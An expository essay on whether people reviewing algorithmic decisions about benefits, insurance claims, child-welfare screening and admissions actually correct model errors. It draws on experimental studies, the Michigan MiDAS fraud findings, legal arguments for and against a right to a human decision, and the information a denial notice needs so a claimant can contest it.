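In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments, run in the Netherlands, in which participants considered a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept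 a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the alertness lasted. A separate survey experiment with 124 police officers also found no automation bias, but officers tended to trust a recommendation when it confirmed their own judgement.

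If reviewers mostly accept advice they already agree with, they will miss the errors they would have made themselves. For example, a reviewer who assumes that people with foreign surnames cheat is unlikely to question a model that flags them too often.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a closely related problem on a larger scale. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that involved repaying money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. In mid-2023 they recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals. Each professional chose between 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

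The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group of 460 chose without a model's advice. Another 474 saw advice from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw advice from a "generic" model, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the two groups that saw advice which kind of model they had, and warned the group with the generic model that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

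Despite the warning, professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who chose alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. A discriminatory model can therefore change who gets a job or a loan even when staff often disregard it.

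The tasks were artificial, and the models may have been less accurate than they looked, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of people. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A reviewer at an insurer might do the same when a denial saves the company money.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

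Some of the most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a software fault in a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

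For a time, a fault gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done on 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 in which the worker had a real choice.

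Workers took the tool into account. The overall share of referrals they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, but they investigated more of the highest-risk referrals and fewer of the others. They also caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the referrals that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The county opened a case after more than half of its investigations of those underestimated referrals and after only 15 percent of the others, so the workers had evidently noticed real signs of risk.

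They were much less successful with scores that were too high. Only in the top range did they clearly investigate fewer of the overestimated referrals. They investigated 66 percent of all those marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those that the software had marked by mistake. (Some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons.)

A false fraud flag is like an overestimate because it makes an innocent person look risky, so the study is less reassuring about denials than its overall result suggests. A hotline worker may face an inquiry for overlooking a child in danger, but usually faces no consequences for an unnecessary visit. A fraud investigator or claims reviewer may be similarly inclined to err on the side of suspicion.

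De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the office helped. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and did not know whether newer staff would do as well.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

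The same hotline provides well-known evidence on whether workers correct a model's racial bias. A team led by Hao-Fei Cheng published the original study in 2022, but the county then supplied better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give the corrected shares of children whose referrals led to an investigation:

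| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap between Black and white children was much smaller in the workers' decisions than it would have been if the tool had been used alone. This is partly because the tool would have sent investigators to 58 percent of all children, far more than the workers did. But the tool would still have been 36 percent more likely to pick a Black child than a white one, while the workers were 16 percent more likely to.

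The first row of the table shows that the gap was almost the same before workers had the tool, so they prevented the disparity that full automation would have added but hardly reduced their own. One worker told the researchers that a prison sentence from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with" the present, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). A model that counts convictions can't easily make that judgement in each case.

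A simple comparison of two periods can miss an effect if the families or reports also changed. A later economic analysis of the same tool's introduction concluded that it did narrow racial gaps in both screening and removals of children from home. Workers can correct a model's bias, and seeing its score can also reduce their own. In a separate field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

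The corrected data reversed one of Cheng's findings. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the workers were slightly more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself, because the workers were not trying to predict the outcomes that the tool predicted.

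### Two scores for the same college applicant

Randomised experiments in working offices are rare, partly because it is hard to justify showing officials a score known to be worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to 73 percent of 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers would see.

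If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

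The experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points in the admission rate to a rise of about 1.1. Only 4 percent of these applicants got in when the lower score appeared, so a rise of 1.1 points would improve their chances by more than a quarter. The study also does not show that the officers decided well, because officers who ignored the score completely would produce the same result, and they would not benefit from a correct score either.

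The university used the scores mainly to help officers decide which applications to read first. It set no cut-off score, and officers also read recommendation letters that the models did not use. An agency that shows its staff a total and a proposed level gives them much less information to check the model's advice against.

The evidence from courts is less reassuring. Lee and colleagues describe a bail reform in Kentucky that set a default recommendation based on risk scores. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores but were lenient towards young defendants whom the tool rated as risky, and they used the scores less over time.

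### Language models and the choice of files to review

When a language model sorts claims, a reviewer may see only those it marks as uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how stable this kind of sorting is. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assigned 1,200 British parliamentary questions to 21 topics under eight setups that differed in details such as the instructions and answer format. Accuracy against human coders stayed between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, but 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels in different setups.

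The effect on review was much larger. Yorke's rule throughout was to send an answer to a person if the model's score for it was below 0.99. That rule would have flagged 0.9 percent of answers in one setup and 41.0 percent in another. An insurer with 100,000 claims could send its staff 900 files or 41,000, depending on a technical choice that few managers would see as a decision about human oversight.

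Agreement between the setups did not guarantee a right answer either. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one. An institution that uses a second copy of a model to check the first may therefore get the same mistake twice. Yorke studied parliamentary questions rather than insurance claims and did not observe any reviewers, so the study does not show how well staff would handle the files they received.

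### Job centres in Poland

Clerks in Polish job centres had the formal power to override the profile that software assigned, but they hardly used it. From 2014, the government sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, and software used 24 items of information to calculate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. People in the third profile, rated furthest from a job, could get the narrowest range of help.

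Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that obtained the official figures. The foundation attributed this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and belief that the software was objective.

The figure limits how many wrong profiles the clerks could have corrected, though no override rate proves by itself that they failed. If the profile was wrong for 10 percent of people, at least 9.4 percent still had the wrong one after review. Like Australia's assessors, the clerks could also have influenced the result through the answers they recorded, and the official count would not include this. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that part of its legal basis was inadequate.

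### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan allows a direct comparison of fraud findings made with and without human involvement. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that checked claimants' records against employers' records and sent questionnaires to the people it flagged. If someone did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could automatically issue a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended.

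The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from roughly the first two years, while lawsuits over the system were under way. It published these results in 2017:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93 percent.

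The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so we cannot conclude from these figures that human involvement halved the error rate. If staff mainly handled cases in which the claimant or employer had replied, those cases may have contained more real fraud from the start. If 56 percent of the people in the cases that staff handled had committed fraud, compared with 15 percent in the others, staff would have produced the figures in the table by approving every accusation without reading it. If the agency instead gave staff the hardest cases, the comparison could understate how much they reduced errors.

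The review also covered only findings of fraud, so neither percentage includes claimants whom a clerk rightly cleared. "Some human involvement" could mean an hour of inquiries or a single click.

Staff involvement did not make an accusation reliable, since staff had a part in roughly 10,000 wrong findings. Under the formula for overrides, an error rate of 44 percent means that withdrawing a finding with no other support is the better choice if a wrongful accusation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a missed fraud. Given the penalties Michigan imposed, a wrongful accusation almost certainly did more harm than that.

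### Where overrides are most likely to help

To override a model usefully, people probably need independent information more than anything else. The hotline workers could compare a score with a phone call and a set of records, and the admissions officers had a whole application, but the people who judged hotel reviews had only the same text as the AI. An institution that wants its reviewers to catch errors should therefore give them evidence from outside the model and a way to get more. Giving them a longer explanation of the same score helps less. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, affected an applicant's grade, and the discriminatory model still influenced them.

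The pooled experiments and the hotline both suggest that people's skill at the task without the model also matters a lot. Having reviewers decide some files before they see the score would therefore help preserve and measure their skill.

Feedback is harder to arrange. Professionals in the European study complained that they did not learn whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For denials, ordinary records would give misleading feedback, because a claimant who is wrongly refused and gives up looks the same in the file as one who never qualified. The random sample of files an institution needs to estimate a model's error rate could supply better feedback.

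The evidence is weaker on whether making overrides difficult discourages good ones. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory investigation, yet they dropped about a third of them. Polish clerks reportedly feared their supervisors and changed almost none of the model's results. A supervisor who discusses a case is a smaller obstacle than one who counts departures from the model, but the two offices differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of supervision.

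None of these experiments randomly varied the advice given to staff who decide benefits or insurance claims, so their numbers don't transfer directly to denials. The general pattern of uneven use of advice probably does, because it appeared among crowdworkers, judges and banking professionals. Reviewers of denials may do worse than the hotline workers, who had far more time. The 11,802 referrals in that study came to about eleven a day for the whole county, far slower than the reported pace of bulk refusals at Cigna.

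## Arguments for and against requiring a human to decide

Reviewers correct some of a model's errors but add others, so accuracy alone does not justify requiring a person to decide every denial. Supporters of this requirement also argue that an institution owes the claimant a human decision. Some opponents reply that a better model would help claimants more, and others that a human signature mainly protects the institution.

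### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the idea of individual justice, which requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can provide it. Applied to denials, the argument runs like this:

1. An institution owes each claimant attention to every relevant fact.
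2. A fixed model cannot weigh a fact that it does not record.
3. A person can.
4. So a person should decide.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly contrasts algorithms, which rely on patterns in populations, with a legal tradition of carefully evaluating the individual.

An institution may have to consider only a few facts, because the law often limits which ones count. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) compares a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an order to "drive reasonably". Under the speed limit, it makes no difference that the road was empty. He adds that even an open standard tends to become a set of narrower rules once officials have applied it hundreds of times. But those rules come from other people's cases, and a claimant under an open standard can still ask to show why her case is different.

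Huq also points out that good judgement depends on generalisation. An assessor who expects a woman's Parkinson's disease to get worse relies on what happened to other patients, and it would be odd to forbid this. A defender of individual justice can accept the point and insist only that she get a chance to show she is an exception.

The claim that a model cannot weigh unrecorded facts holds for a points table, but less clearly for newer tools. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for software that reads the hearing transcript and evidence in an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling. Such a tool could pick up a remark that no form asked for. If so, defenders of individual justice have to explain why software that can take such details into account is not good enough. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions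 about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual complaints about flawed human judgement overlook. That seems right when an official must decide whether a man had good reason to leave his job while his mother was dying, but such considerations matter much less when the official is checking his payslips.

Finally, a person who can weigh an unusual fact might not do so. Binns himself warns that institutions may apply human judgement unevenly and so create new inequities.

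The best defense of requiring a human to decide depends on reviewers being able to overrule the software in practice. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that individual decisions about US public benefits should involve dedicated staff with the time and support to do so. They would first ask whether an algorithm suits the task at all. They also admit that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight work best in benefits offices.

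### Someone to answer for the denial

A second argument is about responsibility. A denial can take away someone's income or care, so somebody must be able to justify it. Because a model cannot be held accountable for a decision, a person must make it. Otherwise, there may be a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* and other work on automation call a responsibility gap.

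Huq doubts that the state always owes reasons, since legislatures pass laws without explaining them and the US Supreme Court declines most appeals without comment. These examples only weakly support unexplained denials, because a statute that promises care to everyone who meets its conditions creates a duty to each of those people, while a court that chooses its own cases has no such duty.

His other, better objection is that people choose what a model predicts, which facts it uses and which past cases it learns from, so human reasons lie behind its output even if nobody looks at the individual file. The designers can defend the rule in general but cannot explain why it is right for a claimant whose situation they never considered. The institution needs someone who can look into that case and change the result, but this person could do so after the claimant complains. The argument from responsibility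 therefore shows that somebody must be able to answer for each denial, not that somebody must decide each one in advance.

Requiring a human to sign a decision may not ensure that they have checked it properly. According to AUSPUBLAW, Nevada hoped that drafting rulings with software would cut the time for each one from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the draft would sign it, while one who disagreed would revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Such investigations could improve the software, but they also make it easier for referees to agree than to disagree. In five minutes, a referee would barely have time to check the draft's reasons against a long transcript.

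### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, studied 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty tools look safe and leave front-line staff, who had little say in the design, to take the blame when something goes wrong.

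Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise. When critics attacked the algorithm, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

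In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy uses the term "agency laundering" for attributing a hard moral decision to an algorithm to distance oneself from it. An institution with both a model and a human reviewer can blame whichever is more convenient.

The weakest part of Green's argument is the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. He acknowledges the study in which child-welfare hotline workers caught many wrong scores, and much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly comes from experiments in which they had little information beyond what the model had. His answer is to make the agency show that its oversight works before it uses the tool.

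He also argues that if a model needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. But a model may be useful even if the agency can't improve it. It might be right for 97 people in 100, while no practical form could capture what is unusual about the other three. Reviewers who could find those three would be worth having, and the model would still save work on the rest.

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score in sentencing. The court hoped that scores would improve sentences, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it. But a judge can let scores influence some sentences and disregard them in others. An institution contradicts itself only if it credits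 its model with better outcomes and then answers every complaint by saying the model made no difference.

His point about blame is hard to dispute, but it supports holding the institution responsible no matter who signs the denial, which would leave the reviewer in place.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust scheme just, and might make it harder to oppose by removing its most obvious errors. This could well be true of a home-care formula that exists mainly to save money. Still, it would be hard to justify leaving a woman without the help she needs to wash so that the formula's critics have a stronger case.

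### Combining the weaknesses of both

Legislators often add a person to a process because people and machines are good at different things. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn against assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that a human-machine system has problems of its own, so the law should regulate the whole system. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulators have done this successfully.

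Suppose a reviewer in a home-care office accepts the level of care the model recommends for nearly everyone, but raises it for claimants whose children write persuasive letters. The reviewer then favours those claimants while holding the rest to a rigid formula. Applying the formula strictly to everyone, or reviewing every case carefully, might have treated claimants more evenly.

Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree with each other. They ask legislators to specify the person's purpose, and list nine kinds of role. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, justify the outcome, treat the claimant with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. These roles have different requirements. A reviewer who corrects errors needs the medical records, while one who is there to treat the claimant with dignity needs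 to meet or at least speak to her, however accurate the decisions are.

### Consistency and its price

The consistency argument against requiring a human to decide is that similar claimants should get similar outcomes, but human reviewers differ from one another and favour people who plead well. Huq's main example comes from American criminal courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. Some of the new variation may have come from judges fitting sentences to the person, though Huq doubts it.

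Davy replies that "consistency is not fairness", especially when the standard is hidden and people do not fit its categories. An invented example shows when each side is right. Two women give the same answers on a form, so a formula awards each of them 12 hours of care. One needs 14 hours. The other needs 20 for a reason that the form does not cover. Reviewers who meet the women award the right number on average, but their awards vary with a standard deviation of 3 hours. A common measure of error is the average squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily:

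average squared error = (average error)² + (standard deviation)²

| | Formula | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claimant, needs 14 hours | 2² = 4 | 3² = 9 |
| Unusual claimant, needs 20 hours | 8² = 64 | 3² = 9 |

If 5 percent of claimants are unusual, the formula's overall error is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 64 = 7, lower than the reviewers' 9. An agency that looked only at the overall figure would choose the formula, and the unusual woman would be eight hours short every week. The reviewers' overall error is lower when more than about 1 claimant in 12 is unusual.

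The agency could also reduce the effect of differences between reviewers by having two of them judge each case independently and averaging their awards. The squared error would then fall from 9 to 4.5, below the formula's 7. This would double the cost of review, so it makes more sense for a decision about years of care than for a small bill. Averaging would not remove a prejudice that both reviewers shared.

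Using a formula instead of a reviewer shifts the advantage from people who can persuade a reviewer to people who understand the form. A daughter who knows which answers score points, for example, can coach her mother to say "every day" instead of "some days".

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that an outcome given a 70 percent chance happens to about 70 percent of people. Huq also requires that the model not rely on flawed data, that it meet the usual standards of its industry, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail for later work.

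He argues that machines usually make fewer errors in prediction, that human review often adds errors, and that money spent on reviewing single cases could improve the model for everyone. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is similarly puzzled that lawmakers want to require human involvement despite significant evidence that automation works, including in health care and public administration.

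Much of Huq's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Many denials depend instead on whether a person currently meets a legal condition. An accurate model also does little good if it was trained to predict the wrong thing.

Huq's answer to individual victims is less convincing. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official found the mistake. Huq thinks it matters mainly whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case, since even criminal courts accept that some convictions will be wrong. But courts accept this because they cannot tell which convictions those are. When a prisoner's innocence comes to light, few people would accept the average accuracy of trials as a reason to let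 the conviction stand.

Huq is more persuasive when he questions whether a human decision is always more dignified. Appearing before a hurried official who ranks your failings can be humiliating, and some benefit claimants might prefer a machine. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity. He wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop". In a benefits agency, this could mean letting claimants help choose what a model measures, giving them a person to complain to, and having someone monitor the overall results.

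Huq would not let machines make decisions that have an ethical element, that have no measurable outcome to predict, or for which there is too little past data. These exclusions cover more denials than they may seem to, because deciding whether something is "medically necessary" or "reasonable" requires some judgement about values.

### Letting machines approve and people deny

A popular compromise lets software approve a claim but leaves every denial to a person. Some US states have adopted versions of it for medical care. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the same rule to humanitarian aid. A model ranks households and builds a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

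The argument for requiring a person to decide every denial is that a wrongful denial usually does more harm than a wrongful approval, and people who get what they asked for rarely complain. The rule therefore puts human attention where claimants need it most. Huq objects to letting people request a human review partly because those with money and education are more likely to ask. This rule avoids that problem because nobody has to ask.

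But the rule changes what reviewers see. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests deserve approval, and software approves 800 requests, 790 of them correctly. Of the remaining 200, 110 deserve approval, so the share of deserving requests falls from 90 percent to 55 percent. This gives a reviewer good reason to be more suspicious, but the reviewer may also count the same weakness twice. If the software did not approve a request because the doctor's notes were brief, the reviewer may treat the brief notes and the lack of software approval as two reasons to refuse. An institution could reduce this risk by giving reviewers some requests that the software would have approved, without marking which they are.

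Requiring a human to decide may also delay denials without improving them. If the reviewer signs off on the algorithm's denials without examining them, claimants wait longer for the same outcome and cannot appeal until it arrives.

Nobody would check the 10 wrongful approvals in the example, because the people who received them have no reason to object. That makes approvals look more reliable than they are. Wrongful approvals leave less for other people when money is limited, and they sometimes harm the claimant. A patient may have an operation she did not need. An agency may discover months later that someone did not qualify for a benefit and demand the money back. Regular checks on a random sample of approvals would catch some of these mistakes early.

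A ban on automatic rejection also does little when a programme cannot fund everyone in the queue, because households that a model ranks too low get nothing even if no one formally rejects them. Nowak describes a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29 percent of households for aid. In a rural evaluation it missed 53 percent of them, although the government's geographic alternatives would have missed 55 to 67 percent.

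### A pension refused on age alone

A man applies for a state pension at 66, but the law sets the pension age at 67. His age is the only relevant fact, so individual justice requires just that the agency has his date of birth right. Parliament can be held accountable for the age limit, and software would apply it more consistently than people would. Huq would not object to a machine deciding this case, and neither would Green, who thinks that algorithms suit decisions that need little discretion, provided the algorithm is trustworthy.

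The approve-only rule works badly in this case because it requires an official to confirm a simple age calculation. Human review helps only if the man disputes the recorded birth date. For example, he may be a refugee whose papers say 1 January because nobody wrote down his real birthday. An official would then have to weigh evidence such as school records or a sister's testimony.

### A home-care level set from 11 clinical scales

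Australia's home-care algorithm, which draws on up to 11 clinical tests, is a harder case. A woman's scores may put her at level 3 while the assessor who visited her thinks she needs level 4. Letting the assessor decide could be fairer to the woman, because the assessor may have noticed something the tests missed, but following the algorithm would treat applicants more consistently. Davy reports that the minister has defended the algorithm by saying that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. Davy accepts that this may be true but replies that people must also be able to understand and contest the new system.

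Huq's test cannot yet settle the matter, because nobody has published evidence of how often the levels are wrong. Green's approach gives a clearer answer. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people alone until an algorithm has proved trustworthy, and even then let the algorithm assist only where research shows that it helps.

The approve-only rule is hard to apply with eight levels of funding because it's unclear what counts as a refusal. An award of level 3 is also a refusal of level 4, and the woman never asked for a particular level. Parliament could solve this by treating the assessor's recommendation as the request. Software could then confirm or raise that level, but a person would have to justify going below it. Assessors might recommend higher levels as a result, so the department would need to compare their recommendations.

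### A disability claim that turns on credibility

A woman says back pain keeps her from sitting for more than 20 minutes. Her scans show wear that causes some people severe pain and others almost no trouble. Whether she qualifies depends on whether the agency believes her.

Given a claimant's record, a model might calculate that 70 percent of claimants with similar records failed, but that figure would be the same whether she was lying or telling the truth. Huq illustrates the problem with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, while out, can guess that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past can see whether it is. Huq thinks guesses like the owner's are acceptable for predictions and that the difference between guessing and seeing matters mainly for deterrence and blame. Still, his limits on machine decisions seem to rule out using a model to judge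 a claimant's honesty, because past decisions show whom officials believed, which is a poor measure of who was honest.

The argument from responsibility is also strongest here, because the agency would in effect be calling her a liar, and a person should have to answer for that accusation. Green would leave such a decision entirely to people.

Reviewers differ most on whether to believe a claimant, and they may find a fluent claimant more honest than one who is frightened or speaks through an interpreter. A second reviewer and a fixed set of questions about the claimant's ordinary day would probably make the decision fairer. Software could still approve claims that the medical records alone settle, which would give reviewers more time to listen to the other claimants.

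## What a person must be told to contest a denial

A claimant must find a wrong answer or a wrong rule before she can challenge it, and she usually starts with the decision letter. Disability Rights Florida's *Self-Advocacy in AI-Driven Decisions* (2026), a guide for patients, describes denials whose only stated reason is a code or a phrase such as "does not meet guidelines". Patients who phone for details may hear that "the system decided".

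A notice can include four kinds of information. The first is the outcome, meaning what the institution will pay and from when. The second is the rule the institution applied, such as a cut-off of 65 points. The third is the data and factors, meaning the facts it recorded about the person and how much each one counted. The fourth is what would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

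### Two notices for the same cut

Suppose the woman in the home-care example has had level 3, or fourteen hours a week, since she won her appeal. A year later an assessor visits while her daughter is staying for three weeks, and records that she no longer lives alone. Her total falls from 66 points to 59. The agency could write:

> We have reviewed your needs. From 1 March your support will be level 2 (9 hours a week). You may appeal within 28 days.

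Or it could write:

> From 1 March your support will fall from level 3 (14 hours a week) to level 2 (9 hours). Level 3 requires 65 points under regulation 12. You scored 66 last year and 59 this year. Only one answer changed. Last year we recorded that you live alone (7 points). This year we recorded that you do not (0 points), because the assessor met your daughter at your home on 14 January. Under regulation 12 you live alone unless another adult has lived with you for at least three months. If you still live alone, you score 66 and keep level 3. A bill showing your daughter's own address would help prove this. We enclose all your answers and points. If you appeal before 1 March, you will keep your 14 hours until we decide.

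| What the notice contains | What she can challenge |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Only the general claim that nine hours is too few |
| Rule | Whether the agency used the right cut-off, and whether the law allows it |
| Data and factors | A wrong answer, the wrong points for an answer, or a mistake in the sum |
| What would have changed the result | Whether the missing condition is in fact met, with the right evidence |

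After the first letter, she would probably ask her doctor to write about her bad hip, which might not add any points. After the second, her daughter could settle the matter with an electricity bill.

A counterfactual is a poor substitute for the other three. An agency could truthfully tell a woman that she would have received more care if she were ten years older, but she could not act on that. If the agency had set the cut-off unlawfully high, advice on how to reach it would also distract from that mistake.

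Machine learning models make the notice harder to write. Yang (2026), in *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid*, proposes that patients receive a plain-language account of the main factors and of what could change the outcome. Yang suggests producing it with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each factor contributed to a model's output. But these estimates can mislead people about what a correction would achieve. Suppose a model gives five extra hours only to people who both live alone and need daily help with washing, and a woman's form says she meets neither condition. Compared with someone who meets both, SHAP would attribute 2.5 of the five lost hours to each answer. If she then gets the washing answer corrected, she will expect 2.5 hours back but receive none. An institution should therefore run any changed answers through the model before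 telling her in a letter that they could change the outcome.

### Goldberg, Mathews and the cost of a better letter

In the United States, the duty to give benefit claimants reasons comes partly from the Constitution, which forbids states to take a person's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this protection to welfare payments. New York City let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing must come first, because a person who qualifies for welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. The city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons and let recipients speak in person and question witnesses against them. An impartial official had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and state the reasons for it.

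Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a prior hearing for Social Security disability payments. These did not depend on poverty, and the decisions rested largely on medical reports that claimants could read and answer in writing. The judgment set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure is due. For the cut in the woman's home care, they work like this:

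1. *The private interest at stake.* She would lose five hours a week of help with washing and meals. If she is too poor to buy the help herself, her position is close to that of the families in *Goldberg*.
2. *The risk of error under the present procedure, and the likely value of a further safeguard.* The short letter hides the wrong answer about living alone, so the mistake will probably survive. The longer letter would probably expose it. Courts look at this risk across the general run of cases, so evidence about how often the model errs is relevant too.
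3. *The government's interest, including cost.* The software already holds the answers and points, so printing them is cheap, though better letters may lead to more appeals.

Judges weigh these factors in words, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 cuts. A fuller letter costs $20 each and prompts 100 extra appeals at $500 each, or $70,000 in all. It uncovers 40 more wrongful cuts, each of which would have taken five hours a week from someone for half a year. The agency has then prevented the loss of 5,200 hours of care for about $13 an hour. A hearing for all 1,000 people, whether or not they asked for one, would cost $500,000. If it uncovered 60 wrongful cuts, each hour saved would cost about $64. Reasons are among the cheapest safeguards, so an agency will usually find it hard to argue that it cannot afford them. (For Medicaid, federal rules already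 require a hearing system that meets the standards of *Goldberg*.)

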